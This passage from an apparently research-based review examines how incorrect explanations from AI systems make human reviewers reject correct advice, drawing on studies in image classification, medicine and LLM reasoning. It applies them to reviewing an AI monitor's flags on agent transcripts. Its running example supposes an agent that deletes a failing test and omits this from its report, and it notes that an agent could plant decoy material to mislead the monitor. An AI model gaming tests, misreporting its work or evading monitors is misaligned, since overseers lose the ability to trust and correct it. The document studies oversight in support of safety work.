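*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the study, again describes 160 participants and the same four kinds of help, so it doesn't add an independent test. It includes a table of earlier studies, sorted by whether the advice and the explanations were correct. Only three studies paired correct advice with incorrect explanations: the bird study, a study of logic puzzles, and the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues.

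### Reasons that fit the answer but miss the point

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 fairly hard logic puzzles, along with prepared answers in an imitation of the ChatGPT interface. Students saw the AI's answer and explanation, chose one of four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The AI's answer was right for 13 puzzles, with a correct explanation for seven and a misleading one for six.

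The misleading explanations gave an irrelevant reason for the right answer. One puzzle asked which word did not belong with the others. The AI correctly picked "flowers" but said this was because the other words were colours. The actual reason is that the other words were all names of flowers.

Students were less accurate when the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001). Cabitza and colleagues report an effect size rather than percentages. A random score from the condition with correct explanations would be higher than a random score from the other condition about 79 percent of the time. On average, the advice helped with both kinds of explanation, but more with correct ones.

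The researchers found that misleading explanations hurt the lowest-scoring quarter of the class more than the highest-scoring quarter (p = 0.04). This agrees with the larger effect on non-experts in the bird study, but each group had only five or six of the 22 students.

The puzzles with misleading explanations were easier than the others, which by itself should have raised students' scores on them. Cabitza and colleagues therefore reasonably conclude that the true effect may be larger than the one they measured. A more serious problem is that each puzzle came with only one kind of explanation, so quirks of a few puzzles could account for part of the result.

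The order of the puzzles may also have mattered. To build trust, the researchers put nine of the 13 correct answers at the start. The other four and all six wrong answers came in the second part of the session, when students had more reason to be suspicious. The paper does not report how many of those four correct answers had misleading explanations. The researchers call the study exploratory.

Cabitza and colleagues named the result the "XAI halo effect". In psychology, a halo effect occurs when someone's impression of one quality affects their judgement of another, as when people assume that an attractive person is also honest. Here, a bad explanation makes good advice look bad, so the person rejects it. The researchers contrast this with the "white-box paradox", in which a good explanation persuades people to accept bad advice.

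The paper's discussion also offers a different account, in which students didn't check the answer because the misleading explanation satisfied them. That doesn't fit the result well, because a student who accepted the AI's answer would have gotten the puzzle right. The extra mistakes must have come from students who chose something else. They may have distrusted the explanation or followed its reasoning to another option. Someone who believes a puzzle is about colours, for instance, might pick a word that isn't a colour. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

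### Whether people noticed

Neither study that asked about trust or confidence found a clear drop when explanations were wrong, so there is little evidence that bad explanations made people suspicious. In the architecture study, average trust ranged only from 44.7 to 48.8 percent across the four groups, and people with incorrect explanations trusted the AI slightly more than people who saw its advice alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct. Differences of a few points are weak support for that conclusion, especially as the group that never received AI help also reported more trust than the group that saw advice alone.

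In the puzzle study, students were slightly less confident after misleading explanations (p = 0.086). Cabitza and colleagues, who used the usual threshold of 0.05, treat this as no significant difference and take it as support for the idea that students did not realise the explanations were misleading. But Spitzer and colleagues call a nearly identical p-value of 0.085 significant in their unaided test. The evidence for a loss of confidence is therefore about as weak as the evidence for a loss of skill, and a study of 22 people could easily miss a moderate drop in confidence.

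Some people seem to have noticed a problem without concluding that the AI was untrustworthy. In the architecture study, people who got incorrect explanations reported more effort than those who got correct ones or advice alone, and nearly as much as those who had no help. They may have been trying to reconcile the explanation with the picture. Comments from the bird study are more direct evidence. One participant wanted the AI to use confident language only if the "similar" photographs showed the right species.

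People shown incorrect explanations rejected good advice more often than people shown correct ones, yet the two groups reported nearly the same trust. Trust ratings may therefore be a poor way to detect the harm from wrong explanations. A company that surveyed its reviewers about a monitor could get reassuring answers while those reviewers were dismissing correct flags.

### What counted as a wrong explanation

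The words "incorrect" and "misleading" refer to quite different faults in the three experiments. The next table compares these faults with the rationales for the 40-step checkout transcript.

| Explanation | What was wrong with it | Closest monitor rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about birds | A false detail about the species the AI correctly named | Names step 31 but misdescribes what the agent did there |
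| Photographs of birds | Examples that visibly showed other species | Quotes passages that plainly don't support the flag |
| Explanations of architectural styles | Real features of the building, used in an argument that did not fit the style | Cites the missing comments and repeated test runs as evidence of cheating |
| Explanations of logic puzzles | A reason that fits the answer but isn't why the answer is right | Blames the tidying at step 22 for the tests passing |

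The comparisons are loose, but they help to explain why the results differ. The photographs, where the fault was easiest to see, had a large effect on non-experts, while the sentences, where a reader needed a field guide to find the fault, had almost none. A monitor rationale that quotes an obviously harmless passage might therefore lead reviewers to dismiss more flags than one that subtly misdescribes the right step.

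The puzzle explanations fit this pattern less well. They were plausible on a quick reading, yet accuracy still fell. One difference is that they included a method for solving the problem, so a student who followed the reasoning could reach a different answer. A false rationale for a flag could likewise lead a reviewer to a different verdict.

None of the experiments included an explanation that reported a wholly invented event. All of them put the evidence right next to the explanation, so a participant could check a sentence against a picture of a bird, or a reason against a list of words, in a second or two. Checking a rationale against a transcript takes longer, and by Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, fewer people check when checking takes more effort. Reviewers might therefore catch fewer false reasons, and so dismiss fewer correct flags, than these results suggest.

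### How often people still accept correct advice

In the earlier comparison, monitor A did better than monitor B as long as reviewers confirmed its wrong-reason flags more than two-thirds as often as its right-reason flags. The architecture and bird studies allow rough estimates of that ratio, w/r.

In the architecture study, people reached the right answer 86.0 percent of the time with incorrect explanations and 92.5 percent of the time with correct ones, a ratio of 0.93. With those values for w and r, monitor A would yield about 81 confirmed cases and monitor B 74, so monitor A's extra detections would more than make up for the confirmations lost to its wrong explanations.

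That estimate is probably too generous, because many participants would have gotten the right answer without any advice. Unaided people got 39.2 percent of the pictures wrong. If advice never turned a right answer into a wrong one, it prevented 81 percent of those errors when the explanation was correct, 64 percent when it was incorrect, and 69 percent when there was no explanation. The ratio of incorrect to correct explanations falls to 0.80, which may be a better guide for reviewers who can't find the fault on their own.

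The bird study gives a lower figure. Relative AI reliance can't exceed 1, and mismatched photographs reduced it by 0.26 among non-experts, so the ratio for this group was at most 0.74. It would fall below two-thirds if non-experts had accepted less than 78 percent of the correct advice with matching photographs, but their overall accuracy suggests that they accepted more. Even so, an obvious mismatch brings the two monitors close to the break-even point.

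| Source of the estimate | w/r |
|---|---|
| Architecture, all correct answers | 0.93 |
| Architecture, errors prevented by the advice | 0.80 |
| Birds, non-experts who saw photographs | At most 0.74 |
| Break-even between monitors A and B | 0.67 |

These figures come from people with little knowledge of the subject, whereas a company would presumably choose reviewers who can read code. In the bird study, mismatched photographs hurt experts' performance less than non-experts'. On the other hand, participants who rejected the AI's advice still had to choose a species or a style, and might choose the right one, while a reviewer who rejects a flag can easily mark the transcript as harmless.

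The experiments also differed in how much a bad explanation revealed about the advice. In the bird study, the AI was right half of the time whether or not its explanation was correct, so rejecting advice because of its explanation could not improve a participant's results overall. In the architecture study, the advice was always right. In the puzzle study, all six wrong answers came with misleading explanations, so an answer with a correct explanation was always right, while one with a misleading explanation had a six in 12 chance of being right.

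With real monitors, as in the puzzle study, a bad explanation may well be a sign of bad advice, because when a monitor flags a harmless transcript there is no real misbehaviour for it to describe. The estimates of w/r come from the two studies in which bad explanations did not indicate bad advice, so they may be too high for a monitor that raises many false alarms.

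## Medical studies in which the explanation points to a place

The people who identified birds and buildings had little training, and the explanations they were shown seldom pointed to a particular spot. Medical imaging is closer to transcript review in both respects. The readers are professionals or trainees, and the software explains its result with a heat map, a box or a sentence about one part of the image, which may be the wrong part.

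### Chest X-rays with text, heat maps, both or neither

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays. For every image, an AI model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the suggestion was right 70 percent of the time.

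Participants read 20 images in each of four set-ups, in random order. One set-up gave them only the AI's suggestion. The others added a heat map that coloured the regions most important to the AI's classification, a written explanation, or both. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiologists' reports and could describe an abnormality's location, size and severity. Participants believed they were working with four different AI systems, but a single classifier produced all the suggestions. The best fifth of participants earned double pay.

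Kayser and colleagues illustrate each of the four cases from the earlier table with one X-ray:

- **Revealing:** The AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and explained it badly. Readers caught the mistake more often than they did with the suggestion alone.
- **Misleading:** The AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, with explanations that the radiologists had rated highly. The explanations drew readers into agreeing.
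- **Convincing:** The AI correctly identified pneumonia and explained it well. Readers were very accurate, especially with text.
- **Confusing:** The AI correctly identified aspiration, which means that food or fluid had entered the lungs, but explained it badly. Readers were less accurate than with the suggestion alone.

In the confusing case, a reader who answers correctly has agreed with the AI, so readers' accuracy there corresponds directly to w, the share of correct flags with wrong reasons that reviewers confirm.

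### What poor explanations did to accuracy

Across all the images, none of the four set-ups was significantly better than another. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the images by whether the suggestion and the explanation were correct. The figures below are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between readers and between images.

| Images | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
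|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Text against heat map | −6.2 |
| Suggestion wrong | Text against both together | −7.3 |
| Suggestion right, explanation poor | Text against heat map | +6.6 |
| Suggestion right, explanation poor | Text against both together | +5.7 |
| Suggestion and explanation mismatched | Heat map against no explanation | −4.9 |
| Suggestion and explanation mismatched | Both together against no explanation | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |
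| Suggestion and explanation matched | Both together against no explanation | +6.3 |

The drop of 4.9 points with heat maps combines results for confusing and misleading images. The AI was wrong about 24 of the 80 images, and if half of the 80 had poor explanations, 40 did. Revealing images, which had both a wrong AI answer and a poor explanation, are counted in both groups. Removing them from each leaves 16 more confusing images than misleading ones. The drop therefore probably reflects the confusing images more, although a very large effect on a few misleading images could produce the same average.

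The rows for right suggestions with poor explanations involve no pooling. In these rows, readers with text were right 6.6 points more often than readers with heat maps. Both groups saw poor explanations, so the difference doesn't show that a false sentence is harmless. The two kinds of explanation were also not equally poor. Kayser and colleagues warn that correctness ratings are not comparable between formats, because a sentence contains more specific information and so can get more things right or wrong. A poor heat map might mark the wrong lung, while a poor sentence might get one detail wrong out of four.

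Some of the study's differences are also no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The benefit of showing text and a heat map together, when the explanation and suggestion match, remains significant.

Readers took 36.0 seconds on average with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent no longer on images with poor explanations than on images with good ones, so the extra time went into taking in the explanation. In the architecture experiment, by contrast, people reported more effort when explanations were false.

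A wrong explanation might also make people less sure of a finding they accept. Among readers who thought a finding was present, the share who called it "definitely" present was highest in the convincing case, and significantly higher than in the confusing one. This evidence is weak, because obvious pneumonia on an X-ray may both lead the AI to produce a better explanation and make readers more certain. If the effect is real, a reviewer could confirm a flag but report it as uncertain.

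### Why persuasive text protects some flags and harms others

Readers agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time when it gave a written explanation, against an average of 63.8 percent in the other set-ups. They agreed more readily whether the suggestion was right or wrong. This kept them from rejecting correct suggestions that had poor explanations, but it also made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it had a well-rated explanation than when it had none.

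Text therefore seems to have changed how willing people were to agree with advice, but not how well they could tell good advice from bad. Heat maps gave them more evidence for judging it. When readers rightly rejected a wrong suggestion, the worse the heat map was, the more useful they rated it, presumably because a coloured patch over healthy lung had alerted them to the error. The same patch next to a correct suggestion leads the reader to suspect a mistake that isn't there.

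Readers had reason to be suspicious, because wrong suggestions came with worse explanations than right ones, as in the experiment with logic puzzles.

Whether a persuasive format is worth using then depends on how many of the badly explained flags are correct. In the earlier example, 90 flags had failed reasons, 30 on harmful transcripts and 60 on benign ones. If text explanations raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the harmful transcripts and 6.2 on the benign ones, reviewers would confirm about two more real cases and four more false ones. A company that considers missing one real case as bad as chasing two false alarms would roughly break even. The 6.2 figure comes from all wrong suggestions, whether well or badly explained, so the calculation only illustrates the trade-off.

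When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, readers who had both text and a heat map marking the location did 5.7 points worse than readers with text alone, and nearly as badly as readers with the heat map alone. On images where the explanation and suggestion matched, though, readers with both did better than those in any other set-up. Adding a step number to a monitor's written reason may have the same effect, making a good rationale more useful and a bad one more damaging to a correct flag.

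On average, readers ranked text explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also judged the system with heat maps to be 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. If an operator let reviewers choose the format, they would probably choose the one that makes them agree with the AI most.

Opposite effects like these may be one reason that research on clinical explanations looks inconclusive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, counted 13 studies of whether explanations improve clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. A study that averages over right and wrong explanations could easily find no effect.

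### Marks placed away from the cancer

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms can miss a cancer by marking nothing or by marking only areas away from the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied both failures in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*.

The researchers assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked only other areas in 11 cases and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from British screening centres judged the mammograms with the marks and recalled only 52 percent of the women with cancer for further tests. Because this figure was so low, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without marks. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

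| Mammograms | Readers who saw the marks | Readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81 | 90 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 53 | 66 |
| Cancer, no marks | 21 | 46 |
| No cancer, marks present | 92 | 87 |
| No cancer, no marks | 94 | 88 |

When the marks were misplaced, readers who saw them recalled 13 percentage points fewer of the cancers than readers who did not. The gap was 25 points when there were no marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, and excluding them reduces the gaps to 12 and 21 points.

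Misplaced marks can't explain all of the 13 points. Readers who saw the marks also did worse on correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not significant, and they recalled fewer healthy women even when there were false marks. They seem to have been generally more reluctant to recall anyone. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

Readers without marks recalled the second row's cancers 0.73 times as often as the first row's, because the second row's cancers were harder to see. For readers with marks, the ratio was 0.65. Dividing 0.65 by 0.73 roughly corrects for the difference in difficulty and gives an estimate of 0.89 for w/r. The break-even ratio is 0.67, so monitor A would be just behind monitor B without the correction but is well ahead with it.

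The software hurt readers' performance more when it left a cancer unmarked than when it put a mark in the wrong place. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers, who knew from an earlier trial that the software caught most cancers, took an unmarked mammogram as reassurance. Some may have searched it less carefully, and others may have noticed the cancer but decided it must be harmless because the software hadn't marked it. A misplaced mark doesn't imply that the mammogram is clear.

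Readers were poor judges of how badly the software was doing. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with roughly a third in the earlier trial. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion in both.

### Right recalls for the wrong area

A mammogram reader can recall a woman with cancer for further tests because of a patch of healthy tissue. This counts as a success if only recalls are counted, much as a count of confirmed flags would include the reviewer who went looking for a leaked customer list. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, used the paper forms from the earlier trial to check how often this happened. Fifty readers had judged each mammogram twice, once with the software's marks and once without, and had drawn what they found suspicious on a diagram.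 The researchers compared these drawings with an expert's record of the locations of 45 cancers, each missed by at least one reader.

| Decision on a mammogram with cancer | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for the cancer | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Recall for something else | 196 | 196 |
| No recall | 704 | 692 |

About 13.5 percent of the recalls were correct verdicts based on the wrong area. Readers also did not reliably repeat these verdicts. When a reader recalled a woman for the wrong area in one session, the same reader found the cancer in the other session about 25 percent of the time, chose a wrong area again about 40 percent, and did not recall her about 35 percent.

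The drawings show that the marks influenced readers, even though the totals were identical at 196. All of these mammograms contained a cancer, so every false mark was on the right case but in the wrong place. A false mark made readers 4.9 points more likely to judge the harmless area suspicious. Readers became 3.7 points less likely to judge a cancerous area suspicious when the software had not marked it correctly, and 2.0 points more likely when it had. The marks shifted readers' attention to different parts of the image but hardly changed the number of recalls.

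Alberdi and colleagues point out that a recall for the wrong area may not lead doctors to the cancer, because the follow-up starts from misleading information. They treat the 13.5 percent figure as provisional, since it depends on one expert's record and on their own rule for deciding whether a reader had found the cancer. Even so, people sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, with or without a machine's suggestion.

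In an exploratory analysis of cancers that the software marked correctly, the marks reduced misses among the less accurate readers but seemed to increase them among the most accurate 10 to 20 percent. The researchers suggest that these most accurate readers may have learned from false marks to discount marked areas that looked only slightly suspicious. If so, the false marks led them to miss cancers that the software marked correctly in later images.

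### Boxes shown before or after the search

The students whom Kunar and Watson trained to find cancers did worse with a misplaced box than with no box, whereas the professional readers in 2004 showed the reverse pattern. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The professionals were told to look at the films before the software's marks, but the students saw the box and image together and, in one experiment, answered in under two seconds on average. The professionals also knew the software well. An earlier evaluation had found that it made about two marks per case, so they gave little weight to a stray mark and a lot to a missing one.

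Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, directly tested the effect of when the box appears, again with untrained participants. Each set of 1,000 mammograms included 100 cancers. The box was in the right place for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. Participants missed fewer cancers overall when the box appeared after their own search than when it appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms.

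The remedy depends on making the second look compulsory, because participants who could choose whether to see the box asked for it in only 34 percent of trials. The remedy may also make the first look less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected to see marks later looked at less of the image beforehand than people who expected none. A reviewer who reads the transcript before the rationale might similarly skim it, expecting to find anything they missed in the rationale.

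Experienced radiologists can also miss an AI's error when the AI marks the location of its finding. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The researchers wrote the AI's verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong, including eight that labeled healthy patients "abnormal". Without AI, the five radiologists in the analysis asked for an unnecessary scan in 51.4 percent of these eight cases. They did so in 86.0 percent when they saw only the false verdict, and in 80.5 percent when a box also marked the supposedly abnormal region.

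The box should have been a "revealing" explanation, since it marked a place where there was nothing to find. It made little difference, and the 5.5-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). With eight images and five readers, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The radiologists also saw the boxes in the last session, so practice may have contributed to the difference.

The experiment can't show what happens when a correct verdict comes with a misplaced box. Bernstein and colleagues recorded only whether the radiologists wanted a follow-up scan, and they acknowledge that a radiologist who rightly asked for a scan may have been looking at the wrong region.

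They did find one influence unrelated to the quality of the explanation. In another session without boxes, the radiologists believed that nobody would save the AI's verdict, and unnecessary scans fell from 86.0 to 80.5 percent (p = 0.03). People may be less willing to contradict a machine when the disagreement is recorded. If a company logs every flag and dismissal, its reviewers could therefore confirm more flags of all kinds, including correct ones with bad reasons.

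### How often the mark is in the wrong place

Few researchers have counted the cases in which AI marks the wrong place on a medical image. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 review of AI that reads screening mammograms, found only one study that examined these location errors. That study reported 18 of them.

In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (2024), readers said the AI had marked the most worrying nodule in 89 percent of cancer cases in the United States and 75 percent in Japan. Most of the remaining American cases had no mark on anything else of concern, but in 4 percent of the cases the AI marked a different finding. So misplaced marks seem to have been less common than missing ones, at least in the American study.

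An AI model can also locate a lesion correctly and still misjudge the case, so a good location score does not guarantee a good detection score, or the reverse. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026) includes a cancer that the model scored at only 0.087, although its heat map overlapped the lesion. Nearly 63 percent of the human readers got that case right.

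### From images to transcripts

Screening and transcript review both involve long queues in which real cases are rare, and rarity by itself makes people miss more of them. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. There is some support for two explanations, that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything and that they want more evidence before they say a target is there.

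Reviewers of flagged transcripts see a higher proportion of real cases than screening radiologists do, but those cases may still be scarce. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of the transcripts without misbehaviour. Reviewers then receive 1,089 flags, of which about 8 percent are correct. That is close to the 10 percent in Kunar's experiments and far from the 50 percent in the 2004 mammography study. A reviewer who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may readily dismiss the next flag if the step it cites looks harmless.

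Both jobs also involve time pressure, which is mostly absent from the experiments. Bernstein and colleagues note that their radiologists often read the images on days set aside for research or administration and were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. Tired or hurried reviewers might check fewer of the cited locations.

A step number is as easy to check as a box, but it has the same limits. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of AI that classifies how far a cancer has spread, explanations tied to individual lesions let radiologists catch local errors but did not let them evaluate the logic of the whole classification. Misbehaviour in a transcript can also depend on how several steps relate to each other. In the checkout transcript, deleting the test at step 31 is serious partly because the test had failed at step 27 and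 because, at step 40, the agent did not mention deleting it.

Medical images and long transcripts differ in how much a reader sees without being told where to look. A radiologist who finds nothing under the heat map still has the whole X-ray on the screen and may notice the pneumonia a few centimetres away. A reviewer who opens step 22 of a transcript sees a temporary folder but not step 31. Readers in these studies could often confirm a correct verdict themselves even when the explanation was bad, so the ratio of 0.89 from the mammograms is probably too optimistic for long transcripts.

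Recalls also lead to further imaging or a biopsy, which gives another chance to find the cancer if the recall was for the wrong area. A confirmed flag gives a similar second chance only if the person following it up reads beyond the cited step. Unlike a tumour, an agent could also mislead the monitor deliberately. To hide what it did at step 31, it could leave something mildly suspicious at step 22 for the monitor to find.

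## Experiments on flawed written reasoning and trust

Written reasoning can go wrong in more ways than a heat map or a box, which mainly fails by marking the wrong place. It can also skip a step, contradict itself or describe something that never happened. Most monitors write prose, so their reviewers will see flawed reasoning that reads well. Several recent experiments test how people respond to written AI reasoning, but only one of those described below deliberately added flaws and reported the results for correct verdicts separately.

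### Reasoning with a missing, reversed or invented step

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to assess one moral judgement each. Participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. The researchers took 400 situations from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. They prepared two versions of each situation, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with the opposite verdict.

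They started from sound reasoning and altered some of it in one of three ways:

- **Omission:** They removed a sentence the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** They rewrote a sentence to deny its original claim, so that it conflicted with the rest.
- **Invention:** They added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

A rationale for the checkout transcript might omit the failed test at step 27. Without that detail, deleting a test at step 31 could look like ordinary maintenance.

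Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The table gives the averages for correct verdicts only.

| Reasoning behind a correct verdict | Trust in the system (1–7) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Reported an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.45 | 5.86 | 4 |
| Omission | 3.72 | 5.15 | 31 |
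| Contradiction | 3.10 | 4.62 | 55 |
| Invention | 3.02 | 4.68 | 51 |

All three flaws made people agree less with a correct verdict, as wrong explanations did in the experiments with birds, buildings and puzzles. The ratings can't be converted into a value of w, because an average agreement of 4.62 doesn't show how many people would have confirmed the verdict if they had to choose. "Correct" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for a monitor, because the labels record what most annotators thought about a moral question, while a monitor's verdict is about a fact, such as whether an agent deleted the test.

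The verdict affected trust more than the reasoning did. Average trust was only 1.97 when the reasoning was sound but the verdict was wrong, lower than when the system invented a detail to support a correct verdict. Across the experiment, agreement and trust were closely correlated (r = 0.82). But a flaw behind a correct verdict still lowered trust by between 0.7 and 1.4 points, so "regardless" is too strong in Park and colleagues' conclusion that users often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning.

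### People who noticed the flaw and people who missed it

Participants who saw flawed reasoning and reported an error rated their agreement at 3.30 and their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who missed the error averaged 4.08 and 3.12, close to the 4.21 and 3.23 that people gave after sound reasoning. These figures combine correct and wrong verdicts. The researchers infer that people who miss an error rely on the system as though the error weren't there.

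Noticing a flaw plausibly lowers agreement and trust, but researchers can't randomly assign people to notice one, and people seem to find more errors when they dislike the verdict. Even when the reasoning was sound, 27 percent of those who saw a wrong verdict reported an error, compared with 4 percent of those who saw a correct one. The people who reported errors had therefore seen more wrong verdicts on average. If the groups were equally large, this difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.6 points in agreement and 0.4 in trust. The actual gaps were 0.78 in agreement and 1.13 in trust, so noticing a flaw may reduce trust in the system more than it reduces agreement with the verdict. That would be roughly the right response for a reviewer who sees a correct flag with a bad rationale.

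People noticed only 39 percent of omissions, compared with 69 percent of contradictions and 66 percent of inventions. Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. When a monitor's rationale leaves out the decisive step, reviewers may therefore confirm the flag nearly as often, but those who do won't know that anything is missing.

Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0 to 40.5 percent. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust. This fits the bird study, where tone did not affect reliance.

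These detection rates may be higher than a monitor's reviewers would achieve, because the experiment asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) that many people barely read explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI suggestion and could change their answer. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw it, 87 percent did not follow it.

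The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But agreement seems to discourage reading. People spent about 46 percent less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them, and in 44.8 percent of all cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. A reviewer who already suspects an agent might likewise confirm a correct flag without noticing that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

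### What an explanation adds to an answer

Other experiments compare an answer that comes with an explanation to the same answer without one. They show whether written reasoning helps people tell good advice from bad or merely makes them more willing to accept either. They don't vary whether the explanation is right, so they can't show how people respond to a correct verdict with a wrong reason.

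In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each saw 16 listings, and the AI's advice was right for 12 of them. People followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time when it came with a written explanation, up from 69.9 percent without one. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with an explanation and 40.0 percent without one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

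Overall accuracy rose by about three points, but agreeing more often with an AI that is right three-quarters of the time would raise accuracy even if people were no better at spotting mistakes. People accepted correct advice more often and rejected wrong advice slightly less often. If both changes are real, they would raise accuracy only when the AI is right more than about a third of the time. In the earlier example of rare misbehaviour, about 8 percent of flags were correct, so the same changes would make reviewers less accurate. If the small drop in rejections of wrong advice was due to chance, explanations would do no harm even there.

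*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when 95 people judged, with advice from an AI, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Written reasoning led participants to reject correct advice less often but accept wrong advice more often, and it did not clearly improve their accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on either error. Professional tutors rejected 20.6 percent of the AI's correct answers when they saw no explanation and 15.6 percent when they saw written reasoning, so written reasoning seems to persuade people who know the subject too.

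These results agree with the chest X-ray study, in which text made doctors more willing to accept the AI's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. They suggest that the mere presence of a written rationale may keep reviewers from rejecting some correct flags, but they don't show how much of this effect remains when the rationale is false.

### Measuring false trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, propose a measure of how often people's acceptance is misplaced:

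false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The participants were high-school graduates who had studied science but would struggle to solve the experiment's problems, which came from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

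| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, although they write that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided argument led people to accept about 4 percentage points more wrong answers but also about 14 points more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong.

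False trust also depends on how often the AI is right, which limits comparisons between monitors. In this experiment, half of the answers were right. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the group that saw both arguments, their false trust would be about 7 percent with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time and about 89 percent with one that was right 8 percent of the time.

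False trust is always zero for correct flags, because there are no wrong verdicts to accept. A reviewer who confirms all 90 of monitor A's correct flags and believes every rationale would get a perfect score, despite believing 30 false rationales. Applying the same formula to rationales would give 33 percent, since 30 of the 90 accepted rationales were wrong. To calculate that figure, researchers would have to ask reviewers about the rationale separately from the verdict.

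### Arguments for and against the answer

Showing both sides produced the lowest false trust, and Palod and colleagues describe it as the only format that genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They recommend it as a first step towards better explanations and compare it to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

The results support the more modest conclusion that the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as seeing both arguments did. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 20.8 points when they saw both arguments, 21.0 points when they saw the full reasoning, and 6.2 points when they saw only the answer. The full reasoning also made people accept more answers of both kinds. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference in how often people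 accepted wrong answers after seeing both arguments rather than the answer alone could be due to chance.

If the effect is real, it could still be useful when most flags are false. In the earlier example, 90 of 1,089 flags are correct. At the rates in the table, reviewers who saw only an argument supporting each flag would confirm about 67 real cases and 579 false ones. With arguments on both sides, they would confirm about 61 real cases and 469 false ones. The company would miss about six more real cases but have about 110 fewer false alarms.

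The experiment didn't vary the quality of the argument for a right answer. Two-sided explanations could work badly when a flag is correct but the reason given for it is wrong. If the monitor cites step 22, for example, the obvious counterargument is that the agent was deleting its own temporary folder. That is true and easy to check, so it would encourage the reviewer to dismiss a correct flag. A two-sided explanation would help only if the second argument addressed the whole transcript instead of just answering the first.

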